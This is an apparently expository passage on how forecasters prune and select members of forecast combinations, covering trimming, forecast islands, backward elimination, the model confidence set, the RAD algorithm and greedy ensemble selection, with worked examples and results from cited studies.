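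The ranking also changed over time. In a later comparison over 40 weeks, Taylor and Taylor found that the mean generally did better than the median after the first ten weeks. But in their longest study, with about 18 months of test forecasts, the median's 95% intervals for cumulative deaths scored 65% better than the mean's. For weekly deaths, the median was only 7% better across all intervals. They concluded that the best rule depends on the number of outliers and the types of model in the pool.

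A forecaster rarely knows in advance whether an outlying forecast is a mistake or an early sign of a real change. On 30 November 2020, one of six models predicted a resurgence of COVID-19 deaths in Poland. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that this model pulled the mean noticeably upwards but affected the median less. The study also notes that taking the median of a few very different forecasts can produce an oddly shaped distribution.

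Even a combination that keeps every forecast may not use all the available information when forecasters know different things. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units. One forecaster knows that a new housing estate will add 10, and another knows that a competitor's closure will add 15. They forecast 110 and 115, but together their information implies 125. Means, medians and trimmed means always stay between the lowest and highest forecasts, so none of them can reach 125. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää calls this a form of inefficiency.

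## How can methods be dropped for their past errors?

Comparing current forecasts with one another can catch a wild forecast, but not a method whose forecasts look plausible and are usually wrong. A record of past errors can expose such a method. The simplest way to use the record is to drop a fixed share of the methods, starting with those with the largest past errors. More careful rules are based on a gap between good and bad methods, on how each removal changes the combination, or on a test of whether a poor record could be due to chance.

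### Keeping a fixed number or share

The forecaster ranks the methods by their error in the validation window and keeps, for example, the best five or all but the worst 25%. Cerqueira and Torgo (2023), in *Multi-output Ensembles for Multi-step Forecasting*, applied the 25% rule to 3,568 series, including electricity use, road traffic and taxi rides. Their 40 models were versions of ten machine-learning algorithms. For each series, they fitted every model to the first 70% of the training data and measured its error on the remaining 30%. They then discarded the worst ten models and refitted the other 30 to all the training data.

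Cerqueira and Torgo compared nine ways of using the surviving models, and the plain average had the third-best average rank. Equal weights can therefore do well once the worst models are gone. But the study did not test the full pool of 40, so its results don't show how much the pruning contributed.

The best share to drop varies from pool to pool. In the second shop, dropping the worst quarter removes D and improves the combination, but dropping the worst half also removes C and loses part of the gain. Samuels and Sekkel (2013), in *Forecasting with Many Models*, predicted the US economy with 126 simple models and got the best results by dropping about 90% of them. They cite earlier studies in which the best share to drop was 80% for stock returns and 95% for Norwegian inflation. Pruning this heavily makes sense when most of the pool is nearly useless, but a forecaster with ten sound methods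 would lose much of the benefit of averaging by doing so.

### Cutting at the first large jump

*Another look at forecast selection and combination* (Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos, 2018) uses the methods' errors to decide how many methods to keep. Its rule sorts the methods from best to worst, calculates how much the error rises from each method to the next, and drops every method after the first unusually large jump. The paper calls the groups separated by such jumps forecast islands.

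A jump counts as large if it reaches the upper Tukey fence for the jumps so far, which the rule recalculates each time it considers another method. For the second shop, it works like this:

| Method | Mean squared error | Jump | Fence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | – | Keep |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | Keep |
| C | 10 | 5 | 6.75 | Keep |
| D | 174 | 164 | 110.75 | Drop |

In a small pool, the rule drops methods only when the gaps between errors are very large. With quartiles calculated as here, it can never drop the second or third method, however bad, because a jump in error at either one also raises the fence too much. It also keeps every method if the errors rise steadily from best to worst.

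Kourentzes and colleagues tested the rule on 2,426 series: 1,020 monthly series from the third M competition (M3), 323 monthly US inventory series, weekly sales of 229 products from a British manufacturer, and daily sales of 854 items from an American supermarket chain. The pool consisted of 30 exponential smoothing models. The validation window and the test data each covered 36 periods, and the researchers forecast up to 18 periods ahead from successive origins.

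The table gives mean absolute errors relative to those of a single model chosen by AICc, which measures fit to the training data and penalizes extra parameters. Each combination weights its members by the inverse of their mean squared errors in the validation window.

| Members | M3 | Inventories | Manufacturer | Supermarket | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in validation | 0.991 | 1.016 | 1.009 | 1.019 | 1.006 |
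| All 30 | 0.955 | 1.020 | 1.002 | 1.021 | 0.991 |
| Best 25% | 0.966 | 0.991 | 1.002 | 0.994 | 0.983 |
| Best 50% | 0.958 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.007 | 0.983 |
| Forecast islands | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 1.005 | 0.987 |

Forecast islands lowered the error by 0.4% to 2.5% on three datasets compared with combining all 30 models, but raised it by 1.3% on M3. Keeping a fixed quarter or half of the pool did slightly better overall, but forecast islands don't require anyone to choose the share.

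These gains are small partly because the weights had already reduced the influence of poor models. A plain average of all 30 models scored 1.040, so weighting by accuracy lowered the error by almost 5% before any pruning. When the researchers based the weights on AICc, pruning made almost no difference, because badly fitting models already had weights close to zero. They did not report results for pruning with equal weights, where it might have helped more.

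### Checking each removal

Forecast islands and fixed shares evaluate each method on its own, whereas backward elimination tests how removing a method affects the combination. Pawlikowski and Chorowska (2018) describe in *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* how they used backward elimination in the M4 competition, where they came third.

They first sorted the 100,000 series into 13 classes by frequency and, for yearly, quarterly and monthly data, by whether the series had a trend or seasonality. They then chose one pool for each class:

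1. Hold back the end of every series, for a period as long as the forecast horizon.
2. Forecast this period with every method, and rank the methods by their average error across the class.
3. Combine all the methods, weighting them separately for each series by their accuracy on earlier data.
4. Remove the worst method and recalculate the combination's average error. If the error rises, put the method back.
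5. Do the same with the next-worst method, and continue until every method has had its turn.

With equal weights, removing D from the second shop's pool lowers the error from 13.06 to 0.56, so D stays out. Removing C raises it to 4.25, so C returns. Removing B lowers it slightly, to 0.50, so B stays out. Removing A would leave only C, with an error of 10, so A returns.

The rule kept C, which a ranking would have dropped before B. Pawlikowski and Chorowska found the same pattern in the M4 data. The naive method was often the least accurate, yet keeping it in the pool improved many combinations. Neither combining a few of the top performers nor averaging all the methods was the best choice.

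With ten methods, backward elimination tries at most eleven of the 1,023 possible combinations, so it needs few calculations. It can miss the best combination because it considers each method only once, in a fixed order. Greedy selection has a similar limitation.

Removing B also carries a risk. It reduced the error by only 0.06 over four months, and if C's bias disappears in month five, as in the earlier example, the average of A and C misses by 1.5 instead of the 1.33 it would have been with B included.

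Pawlikowski and Chorowska reduced this risk by judging each method on a whole class of series. They did not divide the weekly and hourly data further, because small classes could have led them to fit the pool to chance patterns. The chosen pools improved most over the full list of methods in these two small groups, so the researchers suggest that finer classes might help elsewhere. But they measured the improvement on the same held-back data that had guided the removals, and chance can produce a larger apparent gain when there are fewer series. They give no separate figure for the effect of pruning on the final test data. For daily series, they found no pool that clearly beat the naive method, and they used that method alone for about 90% of them.

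### Ranking on noise

All these rules assume that a method with smaller past errors will have smaller future ones. Over a short validation window, the ranking may be mostly luck. Suppose one method's loss, such as its squared error, is 0.1 lower than another's on average, and the difference at a single point has a standard deviation of 1. Over n independent points, the average difference has a standard deviation of 1/√n. If the average is roughly normally distributed, the better method looks worse with probability

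P = Φ(−0.1√n)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The next table also gives the probability when each difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on.

| Validation points | Independent differences | Autocorrelated differences |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 36 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

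With a year of monthly data, ranking the two methods is only somewhat more reliable than chance. Reducing the risk of ranking them wrongly to 5% would take 271 independent months of data, or more than 22 years.

Forecast errors are often autocorrelated, especially for forecasts several steps ahead, because forecasts from successive origins cover some of the same periods. With the correlations in the table, 100 points carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. Adding forecast origins within the same year therefore helps less than adding another year.

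Confusing two methods that are almost equally good does little harm. The danger is greater in a large pool, where some methods will have done well by luck. If 30 equally accurate methods have independent losses with a standard deviation of 1, and the validation window has 12 independent points, the apparent winner's average loss will be about 0.59 below its true value. The losses of real methods tend to rise and fall together, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

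Even a pruned combination of several methods will look too good if the forecaster scores it on the data used for pruning. Novy-Marx (2016), in *Testing strategies based on multiple signals*, demonstrated the same bias with stock-picking signals that were random numbers. He applied them to US share returns from 1995 to 2014 and measured each strategy's success by its t-statistic, the average gain divided by its standard error. For a strategy chosen in advance, a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction should occur by chance only 5% of the time. When he combined the best three of 20 random signals, the corresponding threshold was above 4. The exact figures don't carry over to forecasting, because he also reversed signals that had pointed the wrong way.

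Searching through more subsets increases this bias. As a benchmark, Kourentzes and colleagues took plain averages of up to 50,000 subsets of the 30 models and chose the subset whose average had the lowest past error. Its relative error on the test data was 1.017, better than the 1.040 for the plain average of all 30 but worse than the 0.987 for forecast islands. Part of the difference from forecast islands may be due to the search's equal weights.

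### Dropping only what a test rejects

Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, warn that choosing a model by comparing mean squared errors, without a statistical test, can give inconsistent results. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, provide a test for a whole pool. Just as a confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for an unknown number, a model confidence set contains the methods that could plausibly be the best. The procedure has four steps:

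1. Start with the whole pool.
2. For each pair of methods, calculate the difference in loss at every validation point. Divide the average difference by its standard error to get a t-statistic.
3. Take the largest t-statistic, ignoring its sign, and estimate the probability of one at least that large if all the methods were equally accurate. This probability is the p-value.
4. If the p-value is below a chosen level α, such as 10%, drop the less accurate method of that pair and go back to step 2. Otherwise, keep all the remaining methods.

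Step 3 has to allow for the number of comparisons. A pool of 126 methods has 7,875 pairs, and the largest of so many t-statistics will be high even if no method is better than any other. Hansen and colleagues estimate how high by bootstrapping, which means creating many artificial records by drawing blocks of consecutive validation points at random. They draw blocks instead of single points to keep the autocorrelation of the real record.

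As the validation record grows, the probability that the set contains the best method, or all of them if several are tied, reaches at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires the average differences between methods to stay the same over time. If a recession or a new competitor changes which methods work best, the test's results can be statistically strong but apply only to the earlier conditions.

Hansen and colleagues also describe a version that compares each method with the average of the pool. In Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014), *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"*, they report that a programming error affected some of their original simulations and one of their two applications. They recommend the pairwise version above, because the version that uses the average keeps more methods than necessary. Forecasters can run the test with the Python package arch, which documents it in its *Module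 Reference*.

Four months are too few for a real test, but the second shop's numbers illustrate the steps. If we ignore autocorrelation, the largest t-statistic is 5.2, for D against B, so D would be dropped first. Among the other three methods, the largest is 1.7, for C against A, which could easily be chance. The procedure would stop there and keep A, B and C.

### Gains on US economic data

Samuels and Sekkel compared this test with fixed-share pruning. Each of their 126 models forecast an economic variable from its own past and one other series, such as a share index or the number of unemployed. Using data from 1959 to 2010, they fitted the models to 40 quarters at a time and judged them on forecasts for 20 quarters. The table shows how much each rule reduced the mean squared error of an equal-weights combination for forecasts one year ahead. The fixed rule kept the best 10% of the models,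 and the test kept those with a p-value of at least 50%.

| Variable | Best 10%, full period | Test, full period | Best 10%, to 1984 | Test, to 1984 | Best 10%, 1985–2007 | Test, 1985–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 16% | 33% | 23% | 59% | 10% | 14% |
| Industrial production | 15% | 14% | 19% | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Employment | 21% | 15% | 28% | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Housing starts | 23% | 20% | 31% | 29% | 11% | −3% |
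| Prices (GDP deflator) | 13% | 19% | 18% | 27% | 0% | 2% |

Both rules helped much more before 1985 than afterwards, when the economy was more stable and most of its remaining fluctuations were hard to predict with any model. The test did far better than the fixed rule for GDP and better for prices, but slightly worse for the other three variables over the full period.

Samuels and Sekkel chose both cut-offs after seeing how a range of values performed over the same years, so the gains are somewhat overstated. This matters more for the fixed rule, which worked well only when it dropped between 80% and 95% of the models. The test's results changed little for p-values between 20% and 70%.

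They also ran a model confidence test on the final forecasts, comparing the pruned combinations with the unpruned one and several other methods. Over the full period, the test did not reject the plain average of all 126 models at the 10% level for any of the five variables. The gains look large, but 35 years of forecasts were not enough to establish them firmly by this standard.

A simulation with 50 predictors helps explain why pruning worked so well here and added so little to the exponential smoothing combinations. When all the predictors were independent and equally useful, neither rule changed the error by more than 2%. When a few predictors held nearly all the useful information, keeping the best 10% lowered the error by up to 13%, and the test lowered it by up to 17%. These gains rose to 40% and 31%, respectively, when the predictors also shared common influences, as economic series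 do. Pruning helps most when many methods in the pool have almost no predictive power.

### Why a weak test keeps poor methods

A 50% threshold is unusual in statistics, where 5% or 10% is customary, but the higher threshold gives the test more power, the probability of detecting a real difference. In the earlier example, the losses of two methods differ by 0.1 on average, and the differences are independent with a standard deviation of 1. For this example, the next table gives the probability that each rule drops the worse method and the probability that it drops the better one by mistake.

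| Validation points | Ranking: worse / better | Test at 10%: worse / better | Test at 50%: worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 64% / 36% | 10% / 2% | 37% / 15% |
| 100 | 84% / 16% | 26% / 0.4% | 63% / 5% |
| 400 | 98% / 2% | 64% / under 0.1% | 91% / 0.4% |

With 12 points, the 10% test almost never drops the better method, but it usually drops nothing. Hansen and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a large set reflects how little information the data contain. It can be a drawback for someone who only wants a good forecast, since every poor method that remains still enters the average. A higher threshold removes more poor methods, but it also drops good ones by mistake more often. In a large pool, losing a good method usually does little harm, because similar ones remain.

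*How hard is it to pick the right model?* (Aparicio and López de Prado, 2018) found that model confidence sets were of little use for choosing trading strategies unless the signal was very strong compared with the noise. It also found that the procedure was not robust to multiple testing, even though it is designed to allow for many comparisons. Financial returns are especially noisy, but two years of a shop's sales may not give much more information for choosing a method.

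More data would give the test enough power, but the test could then drop methods that improve the combination. In the second shop, the test kept C only because four months were too few to show that C was less accurate than A. If the errors of A, B and C repeated the same pattern for 40 months, the t-statistic for C against A would rise from 1.7 to 6.2. The test would then drop C and make the combination much worse. When a pool has a single best method, the set shrinks to that method alone as data accumulate, leaving no other forecasts to average with it.

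One way around this is to test whole combinations instead of individual methods. *Selection Confidence Sets for Equally Weighted Portfolios* (2025) does this for shares, keeping every selection whose performance is statistically indistinguishable from the unknown best one's. For the second shop, this test would compare the combination of A, B and C with the combination of A and B, so the result would reflect how C offsets the others' errors. The number of combinations grows quickly, though, and a pool of 30 methods already has more than a billion.

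## Should pruning keep a weak method because it is different?

In the second shop, a good pruning rule has to remove D but keep C, whose errors offset those of A and B. C and D are both relatively inaccurate but add diversity, so neither accuracy nor diversity alone is enough to tell them apart.

In a talk on pruning, Wang and colleagues gave a shorter example. Four methods forecast −5, 1, 2 and 4, the outcome is 0, and the forecaster must keep three of them. The three most accurate forecasts average 2.33. The three that differ most (−5, 2 and 4) average 0.33. The best choice is −5, 1 and 4, which average 0, even though −5 is the least accurate forecast.

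### Choosing methods for the information they add

In 2014, Cang and Yu, in *A combination selection algorithm on forecasting*, proposed choosing members by mutual information. This measures how much knowing one set of numbers reduces the uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. Their search builds up a subset one method at a time:

1. Start with the method whose past forecasts have the most mutual information with the actual values.
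2. Add the method that most increases the mutual information between the whole subset and the actual values.
3. Calculate the error of the new combination. If it is clearly lower, go back to step 2. Otherwise, take out the last method and stop.

A near-copy of a method already in the subset adds almost no information, so the search tends to pass over it.

Cang and Yu used the search to forecast quarterly visits to the UK for each of four purposes of travel, one to four quarters ahead. The pool held five versions of support vector regression, a machine-learning method, along with two naive methods, a seasonal ARIMA and an exponential smoothing model. They chose the subsets using forecasts up to the end of 2003 and tested them on 2004 to 2007. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual value, averaged over the four horizons and five weighting schemes.

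| Purpose of visit | All nine methods | Chosen subset | Best subset in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 7.82% | 7.02% | 6.91% |
| Study | 10.10% | 9.55% | 9.22% |
| Friends and relatives | 5.57% | 5.20% | 5.12% |
| Business | 6.54% | 5.06% | 4.79% |

Cang and Yu found the last column by trying all 502 possible combinations. They did this only as a check, although Wang and colleagues later described it as part of the method.

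The search included Naïve 2 in seven of the eight subsets for holiday and study trips, although it was the least accurate method for both, with test errors of 14.3% and 20.8%. Cang and Yu did not report how the same subsets would have performed without it, so it is unclear whether it helped.

For business trips, exponential smoothing alone had an average error of 4.48%, lower than that of the chosen subsets. Yet for forecasts a year ahead, the search left it out.

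Mutual information also doesn't measure constant bias, which matters when the forecaster plans to use equal weights. A forecast that is always 20 units too low contains as much information as a perfect one, because anyone who knew about the bias could add 20. In the second shop, C's forecast is always B's plus 5, so C adds no information to B. But averaging the two reduces the mean squared error from 5 for B alone to 1.25. The error check in step 3 decides only how many methods to keep, so it can't correct the order in which the search adds them. In Cang and Yu's test, equal weights gave the worst results of the six ways of combining the chosen methods.

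### Screening for accuracy and correlated errors

In *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020) took the nine methods used in the best combination of the M4 competition. They screened out methods that had low accuracy or highly correlated errors, and combined the rest with a trimmed mean. Their combination was almost as accurate as the best one and easier to implement.

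They also measured accuracy risk, the risk of a bad forecast. Their trimmed mean, taken after screening, had a lower risk than both the best M4 combination and the plain mean of the nine methods. But the trimmed mean of all nine methods also had a lower risk than those two, so screening wasn't necessary to reduce the risk.

Separate screens for accuracy and correlation can remove a method that the combination needs. In the second shop, C's errors are perfectly correlated with B's, so a screen that drops the less accurate of two methods with highly correlated errors would remove C.

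Wang and colleagues therefore object to considering accuracy and diversity separately. They measure diversity by mean squared differences instead of correlations, partly because an average of pairwise correlations is not a valid measure of a whole pool's diversity. Mean squared differences also reflect the constant gap between B and C.

### The RAD algorithm

Wang and colleagues designed an algorithm called RAD, for robustness, accuracy and diversity. It compares possible pools by this criterion:

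criterion = average member MSE − κ × diversity

The factor κ, between 0 and 1, controls how much diversity counts. If κ is 0, only the members' own accuracy matters. If κ is 1, the criterion equals the mean squared error of the equal-weights combination, which is the members' average error minus their diversity. RAD uses κ = 1, so a method's diversity counts only as far as it improves the combination.

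The algorithm works on one series at a time:

1. Fit every method to the training data and forecast a validation window as long as the forecast horizon.
2. For each method, calculate the variance of its absolute errors in that window. Remove any method whose variance is above the upper Tukey fence.
3. Calculate the criterion for the remaining pool.
4. Leave out each method in turn and find the removal that gives the lowest criterion.
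5. If this removal lowers the criterion by at least 5%, make it permanent and return to step 4. Stop when no removal does so or only two methods remain.

The fence in step 2 removes methods with erratic errors, not methods with large ones. A method that is always exactly 50 units too low has zero error variance, so it passes the fence, and steps 4 and 5 have to remove it.

RAD is a form of backward elimination, but unlike Pawlikowski and Chorowska's version, it compares all possible removals at every step. This takes more calculations, but they are quick because the forecasts already exist. With 15 methods, RAD makes at most 117 comparisons, while a full search would cover more than 32,000 combinations.

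### Four pruning rules in the second shop

Wang and colleagues also tested three simpler rules to see which part of RAD matters. The first applies only the fence. The second removes methods to lower the average member MSE, and the third removes them to raise diversity. The last two skip the fence but use the same 5% threshold.

In the second shop, the variances of the absolute errors are 0 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and 5 for D. The fence is at 3.9, so RAD removes D straight away. The criterion for A, B and C is 0.56. It would rise to 1.25 without A and to 4.25 without C, but fall by 10% to 0.50 without B. RAD therefore removes B too, then stops because only two methods remain.

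| Rule | Removed, in order | Kept | Average member MSE | Diversity | MSE of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | A, B, C, D | 48.25 | 35.19 | 13.06 |
| Fence only | D | A, B, C | 6.33 | 5.78 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy only | D, C | A, B | 4.50 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Diversity only | B, A | C, D | 92.00 | 65.00 | 27.00 |
| RAD | D, B | A, C | 7.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |

Pruning for diversity alone gives twice the error of the unpruned pool. It removes the two most accurate methods because their forecasts lie between those of C and D. Pruning for accuracy alone is much safer, but it removes one method too many, C.

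The result also depends on κ. After the fence has removed D, the search keeps A and B if κ is from 0 to 0.2, A, B and C if it is from 0.3 to 0.9, and A and C if it is 1. A variant called AutoRAD tries every κ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the subset whose plain average had the lowest past error. Here it would choose A and C, as RAD does. On other series it may find a better subset than RAD, because changing κ can change the path of the search.

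All the errors in the table come from the same four months used for pruning, so they are too optimistic. If C's bias disappears in month five, as in the earlier example, the average of A and B is exactly as accurate as the average of A and C, and RAD no longer has its large advantage over pruning on accuracy alone.

### Results on 103,826 series

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on series from the M, M3 and M4 competitions. One pool consisted of exponential smoothing models, six for non-seasonal series and 15 for seasonal ones. The second pool mixed nine methods, including naive forecasts, Theta, ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a small neural network. Every combination used equal weights. The table gives averages over all series, and the interval scores are for 95% intervals.

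| Pruning rule | Exponential smoothing: MASE | Exponential smoothing: interval score | Mixed pool: MASE | Mixed pool: interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.570 | 24.3 | 1.650 | 16.6 |
| Fence only | 1.533 | 17.8 | 1.616 | 16.5 |
| Accuracy only | 1.519 | 14.3 | 1.516 | 16.1 |
| Diversity only | 1.749 | 47.5 | 2.244 | 22.9 |
| RAD | 1.518 | 14.2 | 1.516 | 15.8 |

Almost all of the improvement in MASE came from removing inaccurate methods. RAD lowered MASE by 3.3% in the exponential smoothing pool and 8.1% in the mixed pool, and pruning for accuracy alone matched these results to within 0.1%. Pruning for diversity alone raised MASE by 11% and 36%, respectively.

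RAD's clearest advantage over accuracy alone was in the mixed pool, where it lowered interval scores by 4.5%, compared with 2.8% for the accuracy rule. Even this gain may not be due to diversity, because RAD differs from the accuracy rule in both the fence and the diversity term, and Wang and colleagues did not test accuracy with the fence alone.

They also ranked the six rules, including AutoRAD, by MASE on each series. In the exponential smoothing pool, the average rank was 3.39 for RAD, 3.41 for accuracy alone and 3.52 for no pruning. With so many series, the difference of 0.02 between RAD and accuracy alone was statistically significant, but it is very small.

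Results varied more for individual frequencies. On hourly series, pruning by accuracy alone ranked best at 2.51, followed by AutoRAD at 2.62 and RAD at 2.71, while no pruning ranked much worse at 4.18. On daily series, pruning by diversity alone unexpectedly ranked best at 3.31, and no pruning (3.39) ranked above RAD (3.63).

The 5% threshold seems to be a reasonable default. For seasonal series, thresholds between 4% and 6% worked well. Yearly series did better with higher thresholds, which keep more methods. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the yearly pool started with only six models. Another possible reason is that the yearly validation window had only six points, so small improvements were more likely to be luck.

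### Where RAD made forecasts worse

The M4 competition supplied about 96% of the series, so it largely determines the averages above. On the M3 series, RAD was worse than no pruning:

| Rule, M3 series | Exponential smoothing: MASE | Exponential smoothing: interval score | Mixed pool: MASE | Mixed pool: interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.387 | 11.4 | 1.382 | 13.1 |
| Fence only | 1.383 | 11.4 | 1.356 | 13.1 |
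| Accuracy only | 1.401 | 13.4 | 1.396 | 15.1 |
| RAD | 1.399 | 13.1 | 1.389 | 14.6 |

MASE worsened by less than 1%, but the interval scores worsened by 15% and 11%. Removing only the erratic methods did no harm and gave the lowest MASE in both pools. On the series from the first M competition, RAD lowered MASE by 5.5% in the exponential smoothing pool and 4.4% in the mixed pool, but slightly raised the interval scores. The improvement in the average interval scores overall therefore comes entirely from M4.

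Pruning also made the prediction intervals less reliable. In the exponential smoothing pool, RAD narrowed the 95% intervals by 35% on average, and the share of outcomes inside them fell from 93.3% to 92.1%. In the mixed pool, coverage fell from 90.9% to 89.4% overall and from 91.7% to 88.7% on the M3 series. RAD selects members by their point forecasts alone, so it does not prevent the intervals from becoming too narrow.

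Most of the additional misses were below the lower limits. The share of outcomes that did not exceed the upper limit, which should be 97.5%, hardly changed after pruning in the exponential smoothing pool (from 95.3% to 95.2%) and rose from 93.1% to 93.6% in the mixed pool. The fall in coverage therefore matters less to a shop that uses the upper limit to decide how much to stock. A forecaster who needs both limits should check the pruned combination's coverage on separate data and may have to widen the intervals.

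### When is diversity worth counting?

Wang and colleagues looked for pools in which RAD would have a clearer advantage. They divided each pool's diversity by its average member MSE and called the result relative diversity. Because the MSE of the averaged forecast equals the average member MSE minus diversity, relative diversity is the proportion by which averaging the forecasts reduces the error below the members' average. In the second shop, it is 0.06 for A and B, 0.91 for A, B and C, and 0.73 for the whole pool.

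They recommend pruning for accuracy alone if relative diversity in the validation window is below 0.2, and using RAD if it is above 0.5. Between those values, the rules perform similarly. The thresholds are close to 0.23 and 0.53, the first and third quartiles in the exponential smoothing test. The next table shows how often RAD had a lower MASE than accuracy alone when the two rules chose different subsets.

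| Frequency | Low relative diversity | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 50.1% | 54.1% | 49.7% |
| Quarterly | 50.0% | 51.5% | 47.6% |
| Monthly | 50.6% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Weekly | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.7% |
| Daily | 38.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Hourly | 16.7% | 44.7% | 44.4% |
| All | 49.0% | 53.0% | 50.5% |

These figures support the thresholds only weakly. RAD won most often at moderate relative diversity, where the rules are equivalent under the guidelines, and it won barely half the time at high relative diversity. The average ranks fit the guidelines better. In the high group, the average rank was 3.30 for RAD and 3.38 for accuracy alone, a statistically significant difference. Wang and colleagues derived the thresholds from the same series on which they compared the rules, so the thresholds would need testing on new data.

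High relative diversity means only that the choice of members could matter a great deal, not that the pool is good. The second shop's full pool scores well above 0.5 because of D, whose forecasts are far from the others and wrong.

RAD's advantage is probably small partly because the validation window is short. The window is often long enough to identify a very bad method, but rarely long enough to show whether two methods' errors will continue to cancel. Pruning on accuracy alone will also happen to keep many methods that differ in useful ways, since equally accurate methods can still produce different forecasts.

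### Evidence since 2024

*Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) measures a model's importance by how much removing it raises an ensemble's squared error. The paper shows that importance depends partly on the model's own accuracy and partly on how far it corrects the other models' errors. By this measure, C is the most important method in the second shop. Removing it from the full pool raises the squared error by 19.9, compared with 4.4 for A and 3.8 for B.

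A model's importance can change when another model is removed. While D is in the pool, B is useful because it dilutes D's influence. Once D is removed, removing B as well lowers the error by 0.06. The study therefore also uses Shapley values, which average a model's contribution over all the subsets it could be added to. RAD deals with the same problem by recalculating the criterion after every removal.

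A method whose information overlaps with the others' may add nothing, even if it is reasonably accurate. *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026) combined four methods to forecast next-day electricity prices in Germany and Spain, then left out one at a time. Removing the ARX model had almost no effect. The paper suggests that such a model can add more noise than information when the forecaster estimates weights from error correlations. Removing MITRA, the most accurate model, reduced accuracy the most, but the other three combined still matched MITRA alone in Germany and beat it in Spain.

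More diversity can also make the combination worse if the rule doesn't filter out bad members. *From Many Models, One* (2025) forecast economic data with a large pool of neural networks whose internal connections were random and fixed. It made the pool more varied by drawing two of the settings at random, which gave about a fifth of the networks a setting that pushed their forecasts close to zero. Methods that learned from the networks' past errors still improved, including one that always follows the network with the best record so far. But for one type of network, combining the forecasts directly gave worse results than before.

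Choosing a diverse subset by hand had a similarly mixed effect in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*. The paper reduced its pool of 90 methods to 27, then 14 and finally 6, choosing methods of different types that were expected to be accurate. For example, it dropped models based on the daily price range from the pool of 14 because other members already measured volatility within the day. The plain average and the median became slightly less accurate as the pool shrank, but the most accurate combinations of all used the pools of 14 and 6, with weights that minimised past scores.

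If many subsets are nearly as good as the full pool, careful selection can add little. In the intensive-care study by Fracarolli and Riezler, eight members drawn at random from the pool of 14 achieved 97% of the full pool's improvement. The combination learned its weights, so it could give an unhelpful member little influence without removing it.

Other recent methods use diversity to set weights rather than to decide which members to remove. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) argues that this is useful when past data are scarce, because a forecaster can measure how far forecasts differ before the outcomes are known. But pruning for diversity alone has given poor results, which shows why a measure of diversity needs to be used together with a record of accuracy. *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination* (2026) also adds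 a correction for diversity to its weights, but suggests that the median may be better when the forecasts are very far apart.

*Back to the Future* (2026) gives diversity a smaller role. It ranks the members by their validation error and uses the variances and covariances of their predictions only to decide how many of the best to average. The errors of the new forecasts are not yet known, so the predictions have to be used instead. They are a rough substitute, because two accurate forecasts of a shop's sales will both rise in December and so have a high covariance, even if their errors are unrelated.

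## How do automated systems choose members and limit the cost?

RAD starts with the whole pool and removes methods one by one. Several automated forecasting systems instead start with the best method and add others. Either way, the system has to fit every candidate and forecast the validation window before it can choose. Pruning at this stage therefore saves computing time only later, when the system has fewer members to retrain and run. To save time earlier, a system has to drop candidates before fully training them, or start with fewer.

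### Greedy ensemble selection

In 2004, Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, proposed greedy selection as a way to build ensembles from libraries of thousands of models. The search works like this:

1. Start with the method that has the lowest validation error.
2. For every method in the pool, including those already chosen, calculate the error of the average that would result from adding it.
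3. Add the method that gives the lowest error, and go back to step 2.
4. At the end, divide the number of times each method was picked by the total number of picks. The result is its weight.

The next table shows these steps for the second shop. Each number is the mean squared error the combination would have if the method in that column were added next.

| Pick | Add A | Add B | Add C | Add D | Choice |
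|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 174 | A |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 0.50 | 57.50 | C |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 2.22 | 16.89 | A |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 12.75 | Stop |

The search picks A, then C, then A again, so A has a weight of 2/3 and C has 1/3. This weighted average has an error of 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the plain average of A and C. Greedy selection needs no separate pruning step because B and D have no weight, so the shop can stop running them.

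The search never picks D because it is so inaccurate, or B because adding A again always helps more than adding B would. It picks C second, even though C is less accurate than B, because it scores the whole combination.

*A study on Ensemble Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Gastinger, Nicolas and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the search that adds a method only if this improves the validation score. It would stop here after three picks. Other versions make a fixed number of picks. The fourth would be C, which raises the error to 0.50, but the fifth would be A, which lowers it to 0.16. Stopping at the first increase can therefore be too early. After 100 picks, A has 62% of the weight and C has 38%, which are almost exactly the best non-negative weights for these four months.

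Greedy selection never removes a method it has picked, but later picks can reduce that method's weight. A method picked by mistake at the start has only 1% of the weight after 100 picks if it is never picked again. Backward elimination cannot correct its mistakes this way, because a removed method stays out. Greedy selection also works with any error measure, such as MASE or quantile loss, and needs no estimates of variances or correlations.

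It can still overfit the validation window. If C's bias disappears in month five, as in the earlier example, the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give an error of 1.67, compared with 1.33 for the plain average of A, B and C.

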